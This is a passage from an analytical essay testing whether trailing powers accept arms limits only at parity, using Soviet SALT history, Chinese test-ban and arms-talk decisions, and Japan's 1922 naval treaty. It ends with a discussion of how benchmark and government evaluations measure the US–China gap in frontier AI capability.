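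Thompson delivered the message on 23 March and received no reply. Moscow's silence is hard to explain on the terms view, because Washington had accepted the Soviet agenda and met the main Soviet complaints in principle. Moscow may have doubted a promise that came without numbers, but it could have asked for numbers. Supporters of the pressure view might have expected Moscow to take this early chance to head off American missile defence, but it did not. Parity-first analysts can explain the silence most easily, since the Soviet ICBM force more than doubled between the end of 1966 and October 1967.

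Vietnam is another possible explanation, and the one Kosygin emphasized when he met Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. The main record of their exchanges on arms is Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*. On the morning of 23 June Kosygin told Johnson that offensive weapons caused much more tension than ABMs. Over lunch McNamara urged limits on both, and Kosygin said he would agree if the Americans considered the whole arms race together. He was still shocked by an earlier speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones, and thought it showed a "commercial approach".

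Two days later Johnson twice asked when and where McNamara could meet Soviet officials. Kosygin offered to return with a delegation of experts if Johnson really wanted to discuss disarmament, but he saw no real possibilities while the Vietnam War continued and the Middle East remained unsettled. He said budget cuts could only be academic during the war.

The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused" by McNamara's talk. The arms control agency's historians go further and say that he was unprepared and apparently did not understand the explanation. But even a Soviet leader who understood it could have objected, because his country was ahead in deployed ABMs and far behind in missiles that could reach the other superpower. A limit on ABMs alone would have restricted Moscow only in the area where it led. McNamara said he wanted limits on both, but his argument about cost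 was aimed at Soviet defences.

China had tested a hydrogen bomb six days before Glassboro opened. In September McNamara announced that the United States would build a light ABM system, later named Sentinel, against the missiles China might have in the 1970s. Thompson gave Gromyko an advance copy of the speech and again asked for talks.

By then Foy Kohler of the State Department had written a paper proposing that neither side add missile launchers beyond those already working or under construction, and that each be allowed up to 1,000 ABM launchers. If Moscow then reduced its medium-range and submarine missiles to a combined 656, the number of American submarine missiles, the United States would cut its ICBMs from 1,054 to the Soviet total. Moscow would have gained parity in ICBMs without waiting for it, in return for giving up much of its lead in medium-range missiles. Such an offer would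 have been close to an ideal test of whether a trailing power insists on catching up first, but the administration took no formal action on the paper.

### The acceptance, and how the talks came to open at parity

Johnson wrote again in January 1968 and received no immediate answer. By April American officials were arguing over whether to send Moscow a specific proposal to stop building fixed missile launchers. William Foster, the head of the arms control agency, thought the Soviets would see it as heavily favouring the United States. The Joint Chiefs objected that any agreement must keep the United States ahead in overall numbers. Johnson sent a letter without the proposal.

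The letter, dated 2 May, asked Kosygin to announce talks while the General Assembly was debating the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons would promise not to acquire them. Moscow's answers came in this order:

- On 20 May Vasily Kuznetsov, a deputy foreign minister, told the General Assembly's First Committee that Moscow was ready to agree on concrete steps to limit and then reduce strategic delivery systems.
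- On 21 June Kosygin wrote to Johnson that he hoped "before long" for a more concrete exchange of views, according to the State Department.
- On 24 June the US Senate voted to fund Sentinel.
- On 27 June Gromyko publicly told the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, that Moscow was ready to exchange opinions on strategic limits.
- On 1 July, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, Johnson announced that the two governments would hold talks.

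Moscow proposed to begin the talks on 30 September 1968. In a letter dated 18 August, Kosygin noted "with satisfaction" that Johnson accepted the proposed timing (*Text of letter from Chairman of the USSR Council of Minister*, 1968). Two days later Soviet forces invaded Czechoslovakia, and Johnson postponed the talks. He still hoped for a summit that autumn, but Richard Nixon, who won the November election, declined to join him. The talks finally opened on 17 November 1969 (American Foreign Relations, *Arms Control and Disarmament*).

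The delay in opening the talks makes the parity-first view look stronger than it is. The talks began as the two sides drew level in ICBMs, but Moscow had been ready to start more than a year earlier, when it had about 85 percent as many ICBMs as the United States and was much further behind in submarine missiles and bombers. The invasion of Czechoslovakia and a change of American president, both unrelated to the missile count, delayed the talks and gave Moscow time to close the rest of the ICBM gap.

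### Why June 1968?

| Possible cause | When it appeared | How well the date fits |
|---|---|---|
| Near-parity in ICBMs | Soviet share rose from a third to 85 percent between the end of 1966 and September 1968 | Fits the year but not the month |
| Sentinel | Announced in September 1967; Senate vote on 24 June 1968 | The vote came after Kosygin's letter |
| American MIRVs | Announced around December 1967 | Early enough to matter |
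| Cost of the arms race | Throughout | Does not explain the date |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | General Assembly approval on 12 June; signing on 1 July | Very close |
| Vietnam | Preliminary peace talks opened in Paris in May 1968 | Close |

The Senate vote is weaker evidence for the pressure view than it seems. Gromyko spoke three days after the vote, but Kosygin had written three days before it, and Kuznetsov had spoken a month before that. At most, the vote led Moscow to make its acceptance public sooner or more firmly. The American programme as a whole is better evidence for the pressure view. By the end of 1967 Soviet leaders knew that the United States was going to build missile defences and put several warheads on each missile, and they could probably see that Congress would pay. But if this moved them, they did not show it until May 1968.

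The Non-Proliferation Treaty best explains why the announcement came in July 1968. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency saw that countries without the bomb were reluctant to renounce it unless the nuclear powers accepted some limits of their own. Moscow wanted the treaty and needed their signatures. Kuznetsov made his offer in the committee that was debating it, and 62 countries signed on the first day. But the treaty required only a gesture, and Moscow was careful about what it promised. It had refused an American proposal to mention limits on strategic missiles in the treaty's article on disarmament. The wish for signatures can explain the announcement, but not why Moscow kept to it after the treaty was safely under way or why it accepted actual ceilings in 1972.

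Kosygin had also named the Vietnam War as an obstacle, and the Paris peace talks made it easier to drop that objection. It is hard to tell whether he meant it, since Moscow negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty during the same war.

Cost must have mattered to some degree. At Glassboro, Kosygin said his government was interested in reducing military spending, and a race in missile defence would have been very expensive for both countries. Johnson said he was under pressure to spend some $40 billion on ABMs. But Moscow was also short of money in 1964, when it refused the freeze and began a huge missile-building programme.

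American observers at the time attributed Moscow's willingness to talk mainly to parity. On the day of Johnson's announcement, the ABC correspondent Bill Downs argued in his broadcast *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity* (Downs, 1968) that, judging by history, the Soviet general staff would not have approved talks from a position of weakness. He inferred this from the balance of forces.

Moscow did not yet have as many ICBMs as Washington, so the parity-first view has to rely on expected parity. That amendment is reasonable, because in September 1968 the Soviet Union was 158 ICBMs behind and had added 176 in the previous eleven months. It could expect to draw level within a year or so, well before anyone signed a treaty. Kohler's draft would also have allowed launchers under construction. Many of the silos that brought Moscow level at the end of 1969 must already have been under construction in the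 summer of 1968, so a freeze on those terms would have left it close to parity in ICBMs.

However, expected parity should also have been enough to bring Moscow to talks in March 1967. Moscow knew how many silos it was building, and American officials thought a freeze would take years to negotiate. If Soviet leaders were confident of catching up by the time of a treaty, they would have lost little by starting talks in 1967. They may have feared an early halt to construction, or been less confident of catching up than the table suggests. But something other than the missile count probably made them more willing in 1968. Most likely, the build-up made limits on launchers safe, the new American weapons made limits more useful, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty determined when Moscow announced its decision.

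### Why Moscow changed its mind about missile defence

In 1967 Kosygin defended anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) as a way of saving lives, but in 1972 his government signed a treaty that all but banned them. The change was real but smaller than it looks, because Moscow had been willing to discuss ABMs since December 1966. It had rejected limiting defences without also limiting offensive weapons.

The clearest sign of new Soviet thinking came in the autumn of 1968. On 16 September Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, gave Dobrynin a list of principles for the talks. The first was to achieve stable strategic deterrence between the two countries by limiting offensive and defensive missiles. Eighteen months earlier Gromyko had attacked "stability" as an excuse for American superiority, but Moscow now accepted Rostow's principles, adding only the word "mutual". It also asked for "equal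 security" and for limits that gave neither side a military advantage.

One explanation is that Soviet leaders had come to accept the American theory that each side is safer if neither can protect itself from retaliation. *The Decline of Arms Control* (Pietrzyk, 1986), a bachelor's thesis in history, describes a lasting dispute over whether they had. Raymond Garthoff and David Holloway thought the Soviet leadership generally accepted mutual deterrence and parity, while Richard Pipes and others thought it still planned to win a nuclear war, as its military textbooks taught. Pietrzyk sides with those who doubted that Moscow had accepted the theory.

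Moscow could also have wanted the ABM Treaty without accepting the theory. Once the United States was building its own missile defence, limits would restrain both countries, not just the Soviet Union. The American system was likely to be better, and missiles with several warheads were likely to overwhelm the Soviet one. By 1971 the two governments had almost exchanged positions, with Moscow pressing for an agreement on ABMs alone and Washington insisting on offensive limits as well. They settled on a combined approach that May. In his *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, Kissinger counts this among the results of his private channel to Dobrynin.

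That reversal is the best evidence for the pressure view in the Soviet record. The Soviet Union was ahead in deploying missile defences but likely to fall behind, and it became keen on limits once the American programme was under way. The reversal also counts against the idea that parity in missiles alone produced the 1972 agreements, because parity would not have made Moscow want ABM limits so badly. Washington had a similar worry about Soviet missiles. In a briefing to Congress in June 1972, quoted by the National Security Archive, Kissinger said limiting ABMs would reduce the incentive to keep deploying offensive systems.

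### What the two sides signed in 1972

The ABM Treaty, signed that May, indefinitely limited each country to two sites with up to 100 interceptors apiece. The Interim Agreement froze land- and sea-based missile launchers for five years at unequal levels.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers allowed | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers allowed | up to 710 | up to 950 |
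| Total missile launchers allowed | 1,710 | about 2,350 |
| Bombers at the end of 1972 (no limit) | 457 | 157 |
| Strategic warheads at the end of 1972 (no limit) | 7,873 | 2,573 |

The totals are lower than the sums because each side had to retire old missiles before it could reach its full number of submarine launchers. Even so, Moscow could add submarine missiles, since by Norris and Cochran's count it had only 503 at the end of 1972. The United States had no plans to add launchers, so the freeze restrained a Soviet build-up with little effect on American forces.

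The agreement did not limit MIRVs. Cameron (2025), in *Negotiating Primacy*, argues that this favoured the United States, which had put them on land-based missiles in 1970 and on submarine missiles in 1971. The Soviet Union did not put them on land-based missiles until 1974 or on submarine missiles until 1979. Cameron also notes that a freeze on launchers made MIRVs more dangerous, because it limited the number of targets while each side could keep adding warheads to attack them.

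The omission was partly deliberate. Cameron uses the historian John Maurer's distinction between "cooperative" and "competitive" arms controllers in Nixon's government. The first group, which included the chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, wanted to limit MIRVs because they threatened each side's ability to retaliate. The second wanted to keep the American lead. Johnson's advisers had already left MIRVs out of their 1968 position and let flight tests go ahead, although Fisher warned in October of that year that the tests might prevent the talks from succeeding. In 1970 each side proposed a ban on terms that suited itself. The Americans asked for on-site inspection. The Soviet version would have stopped production and deployment but not tests, so Moscow could have kept learning to make MIRVs while the Americans stopped deploying them.

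This evidence fits the weak form of the parity-first view if parity means parity in launchers. Moscow accepted a freeze on launchers, where it had caught up, and left itself free to compete in warheads, where it trailed by three to one. The ABM Treaty fits less neatly, because Moscow accepted it more because of what the United States was about to build than because of what the Soviet Union had already built.

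Moscow also kept adding ICBMs after it drew level with the United States, and by the end of 1972 it had nearly one and a half times as many. This is consistent with the view that it wanted superiority, but also with the view that it wanted only equality, because the extra missiles helped to offset the American lead in bombers and warheads.

### The quarrel over what counted as parity

American officials had resisted the language of equality when the United States was ahead. After Moscow asked for "equal security" in 1968, the Pentagon wanted to delete the word "equal" in case it implied equal numbers in one or more areas. Other officials pointed out that the two governments had already endorsed a balance in their joint principles of 1961. They settled on "security should be assured equally for both sides", which avoided promising any particular number. The official history of the Joint Chiefs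 of Staff confirms that the Chiefs wanted to preserve strategic superiority during the Johnson years.

The 1972 Interim Agreement allowed the Soviet Union more missile launchers than the United States, and American critics demanded equal numbers. Senator Henry Jackson secured an amendment to Congress's resolution approving the agreement. It urged the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. Jackson was judging the agreement mainly by the weapons it limited. The Nixon administration could answer that American bombers and MIRVs, which the agreement did not limit, more than made up the difference.

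His amendment suggests that Americans were also reluctant to accept unequal limits. Congress approved the agreement despite its lower ceilings for the United States, which had more bombers and three times as many warheads. It was therefore willing to let the country trail in one measure for five years, but not permanently. Moscow had accepted temporary inferiority on similar terms in its 1955 disarmament proposal.

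Pietrzyk thinks the two countries could hardly have found a reliable parity. Their forces differed in kind, and neither could predict what the other would build, so each planned for the worst. He thinks misunderstanding may even have helped relations improve by hiding how far apart the two governments were. SALT I partly supports this view. Moscow could claim that the agreement recognized it as an equal, and Nixon could tell Congress that the United States was still ahead where it mattered. A single measure that counted missiles, bombers and warheads together would have forced one side to give up its claim.

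## Whether China and Japan behaved as Moscow did

The Soviet Union is only one case, and Moscow may have refused limits for reasons of its own. China and Japan also negotiated over arms limits while trailing. China matters most because the prediction about AI concerns the same government, which has trailed the United States in nuclear weapons since its first test in 1964. Japan is useful because in 1922 it signed a treaty that openly fixed its inferiority, which a trailing power will not do according to the weak form of the parity-first view.

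### China and the two test bans

China denounced the 1963 test ban that Moscow signed, and did so again on 16 October 1964, when it announced its first nuclear test. The announcement called the treaty a "big fraud" meant to consolidate the signatories' nuclear monopoly, according to *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* (Rust 2025), an analysis for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group. The announcement also said that American nuclear threats in the 1950s had forced China to build a bomb.

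So two trailing powers made opposite choices about the same treaty. The Soviet Union had conducted 221 tests before it signed and could continue testing underground, while China had conducted none. China could also have tested underground, but that is harder for a beginner, and China did not manage it until 1969. The treaty would therefore have restricted China much more than it restricted the Soviet Union. Both the parity-first view and the terms view can explain these choices, though China was also in a bitter dispute with Moscow and had a political reason to attack anything Moscow signed.

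In the same announcement, China proposed a summit of all countries on the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons. As a first step, the nuclear powers would promise not to use them. Moscow had done much the same in 1948, when it proposed a total ban and privately ruled out production quotas. A total ban would have required China to give up a programme that had just produced its first explosion, and the United States to give up tens of thousands of warheads.

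China behaved differently in September 1996, when it was among the first to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. By the usual count, the United States had then carried out 1,030 tests and China 45. The treaty limits warhead development, a capability in which China trailed, so China seems to have accepted a lasting disadvantage.

Supporters of the weak form have some good replies. China kept testing while the treaty was under negotiation and carried out its last announced test eight weeks before signing. Khrushchev also signed the 1963 test ban after a heavy series of tests. The Comprehensive Test Ban has never entered into force, and neither China nor the United States has ratified it. Both say they have stopped testing, although American officials have questioned since 2020 whether China keeps strictly to zero explosive yield. The treaty also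 leaves each country free to build more warheads of designs it has already tested.

Even so, a government determined to catch up in warhead design would have wanted more than 45 tests. American scientists had far more test data and better computers for using it. China may have signed partly to avoid standing alone. Hiim and Trøan (2021), in *China's Atomic Pessimism and the Future of Arms Control*, report that Chinese strategists have long worried that isolation in disarmament talks would harm their country's image. *China and Nuclear Arms Control* (2023), an archive's summary of a Cold War assessment, attributes to Beijing the aims of gaining respectability abroad and keeping the freedom to expand its arsenal. The 1996 treaty could serve both aims at once.

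The weak form of the claim still fits this case if its defenders narrow it to limits on the number of weapons. They had to narrow it in the same way to explain Khrushchev's offer of a complete test ban in December 1962.

### The refusal of three-way talks

When Chinese vice premier Liu He was in Washington for trade talks in April 2019, President Trump suggested to him that the United States, Russia and China pursue arms control together. Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, had complained that China could build "to an unlimited level" outside any agreement. The Arms Control Association's *China's Stance on Nuclear Arms Control and New START* reports that in May Trump said China would very much like to be part of a deal, but Beijing refused.

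The administration kept pressing China to join arms talks in 2020, and at one point linked Chinese participation to the extension of New START, the 2010 treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. According to the Associated Press (2020), Fu Cong, the head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, told reporters on 8 July that Beijing would be happy to join "the next day" if Washington came down to China's level, but that he knew this would not happen. CNN's *China says it won't join nuclear talks* (2020) put the Chinese arsenal at about 320 warheads and the American one at 5,000 or more, so the United States would have had to give up about 94 percent of its warheads to match China.

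Fu's condition is a very plain official statement of the parity-first position, but it is weak evidence of what China would do at parity. He was answering a public challenge and expected a refusal. He also promised only to join talks, not to sign an agreement. And he wanted the leading power to reduce its arsenal, as Gromyko had when he asked for low, equal numbers of missiles in 1962.

China had also changed its conditions before. In 1982 it asked the two superpowers to cut their arsenals by half and said the other nuclear powers would then join. When Washington and Moscow began to negotiate cuts of about that size later in the decade, Beijing asked for "drastic" reductions instead. This looks like stalling, although half of either superpower's arsenal would still have been many times larger than China's.

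The American invitation was also a weak test. China Daily (2020) reported that Fu called it a ploy to give Washington a pretext for leaving New START. Fu was partisan, but more detached critics also found little in the invitation. The Chinese arms control scholar Wu Riqiang noted that the Trump administration never proposed a substantive plan, and Hiim and Trøan found few specific American proposals that could suit China's interests. They also quote the American envoy, Marshall Billingslea, who boasted that Washington could outspend any rival "into oblivion". If he meant to frighten Beijing into talks, as the pressure view recommends, he failed.

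Washington could have run a better test by offering China the New START ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads. China stores most of its warheads away from its missiles. Rust counts only 24 as deployed in 2025 and thinks China is unlikely ever to reach the ceiling. China could therefore have signed without giving up any weapons or any growth it was likely to want.

China might still have refused because of inspections. Wu explains in *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition*, published in a Chinese journal in November 2021, that China protects its missiles by hiding and moving them, so on-site inspections like those in American-Russian treaties would weaken its deterrent. Soviet leaders had a similar reason in 1961 to keep inspectors away from their few unhardened missile sites. Better inspection terms or a larger Chinese force might remove this objection.

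China has also avoided limits on weapons in which it leads. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. China was not a party and kept building such missiles, while the United States had none. Carnegie Endowment (2020) argues that China unwittingly helped to end the treaty by doing so. Russia had complained since the mid-2000s that its neighbours could build missiles that the treaty barred it from having. Russia later deployed a missile that Washington considered a violation, and the United States withdrew. China then faced possible American deployments in Asia.

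China was ahead in these missiles, so the parity-first view can't explain why it stayed out. China had more to lose than to gain from a limit. Kosygin had a similar reason to resist limits on missile defence in 1967, since Moscow had a head start there.

### From the 2023 consultations to the white paper

American and Chinese officials held rare arms control consultations in November 2023. According to Rust, Washington wanted to manage competition and reduce nuclear risks, while Beijing emphasized cooperation over competition. Neither side was negotiating a cap. In July 2024 China suspended the consultations to protest American arms sales to Taiwan.

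The nuclear balance does not explain why China stopped the talks when it did. China had agreed to talk while far behind, and it stopped over Taiwan, in line with its position that nuclear issues should not be separated from the wider relationship. A sceptic could argue that Taiwan was an excuse and that China never meant to bargain. Because the talks concerned rules of conduct and had hardly begun, we can learn little from them about China's willingness to limit capabilities.

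In November 2025, China's State Council Information Office set out the government's conditions in a white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*. The government wants the countries with the largest arsenals to make "drastic and substantive" reductions first, in a verifiable and legally binding way. The other nuclear powers should join the negotiations "when conditions are ripe". The paper doesn't give a number or ratio for judging when that is, so this condition is harder to measure than the one Fu set in 2020.

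New START expired ten weeks later. Washington and Moscow then had no treaty limiting their strategic forces, let alone one reducing them, so China's stated condition was even further from being met.

The rest of the document describes a government that is willing to accept some kinds of agreement:

- China supports a treaty to stop the production of nuclear material for weapons, but only through the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where any member can block a decision.
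- It has proposed since 1994 that the five recognized nuclear powers promise one another not to use nuclear weapons first.
- It has an agreement with Russia on notifying each other of missile launches, and it gave other countries advance notice of a long-range test over the Pacific in September 2024.
- It belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and by the end of 2024 had received 701 on-site inspections under it, 508 of them at civilian factories.

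These are China's own claims, and it had an interest in making the list look long. Its support for halting production of nuclear material for weapons requires no action from it while the Geneva conference is deadlocked. The chemical inspections are the most informative because they show that Beijing does not reject foreign inspectors on principle. The convention bans chemical weapons for everyone, so it does not preserve any country's advantage, and visits to chemical plants do not help an enemy find missiles.

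### How Chinese strategists read the Soviet record

McGuire writes that Chinese military strategists call arms control a "struggle" and partly blame Soviet concessions for the Soviet decline. The first claim is well supported. Hiim and Trøan, who studied a decade of Chinese assessments, trace the idea of arms control as struggle to the 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, an authoritative military text. They find that many Chinese strategists regard U.S. proposals as a trap, designed to lock in American nuclear superiority and to make China look bad if it refuses. But some of the same strategists thought agreements between Washington and Moscow could help China by lowering the risk of war and restraining military spending.

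There is less evidence for the second idea. McGuire names no text, and Wu's study of the Soviet-American talks does not reach that conclusion. Wu thinks the two countries had a common interest in preventing nuclear war and that their agreements served it. He also thinks each side used the talks to restrict its rival and steer competition towards its own strengths. For example, the Americans tried to limit heavy Soviet missiles and Moscow American missile defence.

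A suspicious Chinese reader could find plenty in his account to support the idea that Moscow conceded too much:

- In the first strategic arms talks, Kissinger expected Moscow to refuse on-site inspection. He attached it to the options he did not want, including a ban on missiles with several warheads, so that Moscow would reject them.
- The bargain of 1972 exchanged limits on American missile defence for limits on Soviet missiles. Moscow was adding about 200 missiles a year, while Congress had no plans to pay for a large defence system.
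- In the 1980s Gorbachev stopped insisting that a treaty on medium-range missiles count British and French weapons, and Moscow gradually stopped making limits on missiles depend on limits on defences.

Wu reports these events without calling them mistakes. He warns in general that a country can harm itself by conceding too much to get an agreement or by building too many weapons. He advises Beijing to drop its "fear and resistance", publish its approximate number of warheads and design its own proposals before negotiations begin. One scholar can't speak for the Chinese military, and the secrecy he criticizes is still official policy. But his article shows that Chinese experts can study the Soviet precedent closely and conclude in favour of negotiating.

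Wu also suggests a threshold other than parity, namely China's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive an attack. *Keeping Pace with the Times* (Wu 2025) describes a Chinese tradition, formed by long weakness, of putting the build-up of forces ahead of reassuring others and keeping those forces highly secret. According to Rust, Wu now expects China's confidence to rise as its arsenal grows, and this to push Beijing towards accepting measures that reduce nuclear risk.

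A country can reach that point long before it has as many warheads as its rival. Academic estimates that Wu cites put China's stockpile at 240 warheads in 2011 and 350 in 2020, and the Pentagon expected it to reach at least 1,000 by 2030. The American stockpile has been near 3,800. If Wu is right, China could become more willing to negotiate when it has about a quarter as many warheads as the United States.

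But the threshold also depends on American decisions. Few Chinese warheads would survive a first strike, and even a small missile defence might stop those that did. As American defences improve, China needs more missiles to feel equally safe. Hiim and Trøan therefore doubt that any agreement limited to nuclear weapons could attract Beijing, and think Washington may have to negotiate over missile defence too.

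In an editor's note to an essay by Wu (2025), Daniel Byman observed that many Americans had hoped China would follow the Soviet path into arms control as its forces grew, but so far it has not. This could be because China is still far behind, as the parity-first view suggests, or because nobody has yet offered it suitable terms.

### Japan accepts 60 per cent, then demands equality

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships. At a conference in Washington in 1921 and 1922, they agreed to stop. The Washington Naval Treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each of battleships and battlecruisers, and Japan 315,000, or 60 percent as much. The treaty was a capability limit in the strict sense, and it fixed Japan's allowance 210,000 tons below that of each of the other two.

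Japan's navy had wanted a fleet 70 percent the size of America's. Its planners believed an attacking fleet needed about one and a half times the defender's strength. A 60 percent limit would make the American fleet 1.67 times the size of Japan's, large enough to defeat it by that theory, while a 70 percent limit would reduce the ratio to 1.43, which was too low. The American negotiators held firm, helped by codebreakers who had read in Tokyo's telegrams that the Japanese delegation could settle for 60 percent.

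Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, led the delegation and overruled the objectors. In a message he dictated to his ministry in December 1921, he argued that Japan could not fight the United States without money, and that only the United States could lend it enough. Japan was already spending nearly a third of its national budget on the navy. The United States was in the middle of a huge building programme and could easily afford more, so the gap between the two navies would probably have widened without a treaty.

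Japan also won a promise from the Americans and British not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. The promise did not cover Hawaii or Singapore. An American fleet heading for Japan would have had to fight thousands of miles from its nearest major base, so the 60 percent ratio was better for Japan than it appeared. But Japan gave up its alliance with Britain, and the much looser four-power pact that replaced it was a poor substitute.

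Katō's reasoning fits the pressure view closely, because he accepted limits when he expected to fall further behind. The promise about bases fits the terms view, because the Japanese delegation made it a condition of accepting the ratio. The weak form of the parity-first view fails here. Defending it on the grounds that Japan had parity or better in its own waters would mean choosing the measure after seeing the result. Because battleships could not be hidden, inspection can't explain the outcome either way.

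The arrangement lasted less than fifteen years. In 1930 a treaty signed in London extended the 60 percent ratio to heavy cruisers, though it gave Japan about 70 percent in smaller surface ships and equality in submarines. The treaty infuriated Japanese naval officers and nationalists. In 1934 Japan demanded one common ceiling for all three navies, which would have let it build up to the American level. The United States and Britain refused, and in December Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required. It walked out of the next naval conference in January 1936.

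Japan thus accepted inferiority when it felt weak and demanded equality when it felt stronger, the reverse of what the parity-first view predicts. Much else had changed by then, including the conquest of Manchuria in 1931 and the growing power of the armed forces in Japanese politics. Supporters of the parity-first view can fairly say that an unequal limit may not last. But Katō was right that Japan would lose an arms race without limits. In 1940 Congress ordered an expansion of the American fleet by about 70 percent, which Japan could not match.

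### Did the limit lock in the gap?

A simple way to sort these decisions is by whether the limit would have kept the trailing power behind. If that were all that mattered, trailing powers would refuse every limit that would keep them behind and accept the rest.

| Decision | Would the limit lock in the gap? | Response | Does the rule fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, Baruch Plan, 1946 | Yes, until the last stage | Refused | Yes |
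| Soviet Union, test ban, 1963 | Mostly no | Signed | Yes |
| Soviet Union, missile freeze, 1964 | Yes | Refused | Yes |
| Soviet Union, launcher freeze, 1972 | No | Signed | Yes |
| China, test ban, 1963 | Yes | Refused | Yes |
| China, chemical weapons ban, 1993 | No | Signed | Yes |
| China, complete test ban, 1996 | Yes, in warhead design | Signed | No |
| China, INF Treaty | No, since China led | Stayed out | No |
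| China, three-way talks, 2019–20 | Unknown, as Washington offered no terms | Refused | Can't tell |
| Japan, Washington treaty, 1922 | Yes | Signed | No |
| Japan, naval talks, 1934–36 | Yes | Left | Yes |

The rule fits seven of the eleven decisions, but the cases are few and some of the answers are debatable, so the count means little as a statistic. Still, the rule explains the decisions better than the balance of power alone. It explains why Moscow and Beijing disagreed about the 1963 treaty, and why Moscow signed it but refused a freeze a few months later, although the balance had hardly changed.

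Of the cases that don't fit the pattern, the INF Treaty is the easiest to explain, since a country that is ahead has no gap to close and will resist a limit that takes away its lead. The other two are more serious exceptions, because in both a trailing power knowingly accepted a lasting disadvantage. Japan did so because it expected a worse gap without the treaty, and because the promise about bases made the gap it accepted less dangerous. China seems to have decided in 1996 that its reputation was worth more to it than further tests.

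Japan's choice suggests that it is better to ask whether the trailing power expected to be further behind with the limit or without it. A government at 60 percent of its rival's strength has reason to accept a freeze if it expects to fall to 40 percent, but not if it expects to reach parity. These expectations explain why Japan accepted a limit in 1922 and why Moscow, which was about to build missiles very quickly, refused a freeze in 1964. They also explain why Moscow wanted limits on missile defence once the American programme was under way.

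But it is harder to test, because expectations leave less evidence than tonnage does. An analyst who knows that a government signed can always assume it was pessimistic. Katō's own words from 1921 show what he expected. For China's 1996 decision, historians have mostly official statements and later interviews, so the preference for reputation over further tests remains an inference.

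## Whether frontier AI has a recognizable parity point

The prediction that China will accept limits once it catches up depends on both governments being able to tell when it has. Nuclear negotiators could look for parity by counting launchers. AI analysts have half a dozen measures, and in 2026 some show China almost level with the United States while others show it far behind.

### Why launchers could be counted

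The number of launchers was a poor measure of nuclear strength, but launchers were easy to count. Silos stayed in place and satellites could photograph them, so Washington could publish a Soviet total without Moscow's help. Even a rapid build-up took years, so the count changed slowly enough for diplomats to write it into the 1972 ceilings.

Frontier AI has almost none of the features that made parity in missiles recognizable. A model is a file that its owner can copy in hours, and photographs can't show how well it works. A company may finish a model months before outsiders hear of it, and one release can change the rankings in a day. Data centres are more like missile silos because they are large, slow to build and hard to hide, but two companies with equal data centres can produce very different models.

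### The lag in months

The most common measure of the gap is how long ago the best American models matched today's best Chinese models. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It finds that American companies have built every leading model since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. The table behind that estimate ends in December 2025.

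According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, have trailed the best closed models since January 2026 by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. Those two numbers don't fit together well, because Epoch AI also reports that the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points would take nearly seven months.

The mismatch arises partly because scores rise in jumps. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 explains that a Chinese model's lag can be measured from the nearest American model above it, from the nearest one below it, or from a smooth line through all the American models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. It lags by five months if measured from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored slightly higher, and by more than eight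 months if measured from OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored slightly lower. If we instead divide the difference in score between Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5, released the same week, by 14 points a year, the lag is just under six months.

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes GPT-5.5's score of 158.2. Some of that uncertainty probably affects all models alike, so the two were not necessarily equal. Still, officials could have disagreed in April about whether China had reached parity, with a Chinese official citing the interval and an American citing the score.

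The US government tests models itself through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model from April, lagged by about eight months across five fields, from mathematics to cyberattacks. By June the lag was shorter. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model was about as capable overall as an American model six months older, and that it matched one four months older in cyber tasks.

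Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found much the same for cyber tasks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The lag was shorter on narrow tasks and longer on simulated attacks that required many steps in a row. AISI warns against generalizing these results to other capabilities. It also compared Chinese models with American ones released by February, before two American models made an unusually large advance in April.

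Then Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. The analyst Ryan Fedasiuk said China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But a week after the release, the British and American institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best models on cyber tasks. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program in 41 tests, while the best models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

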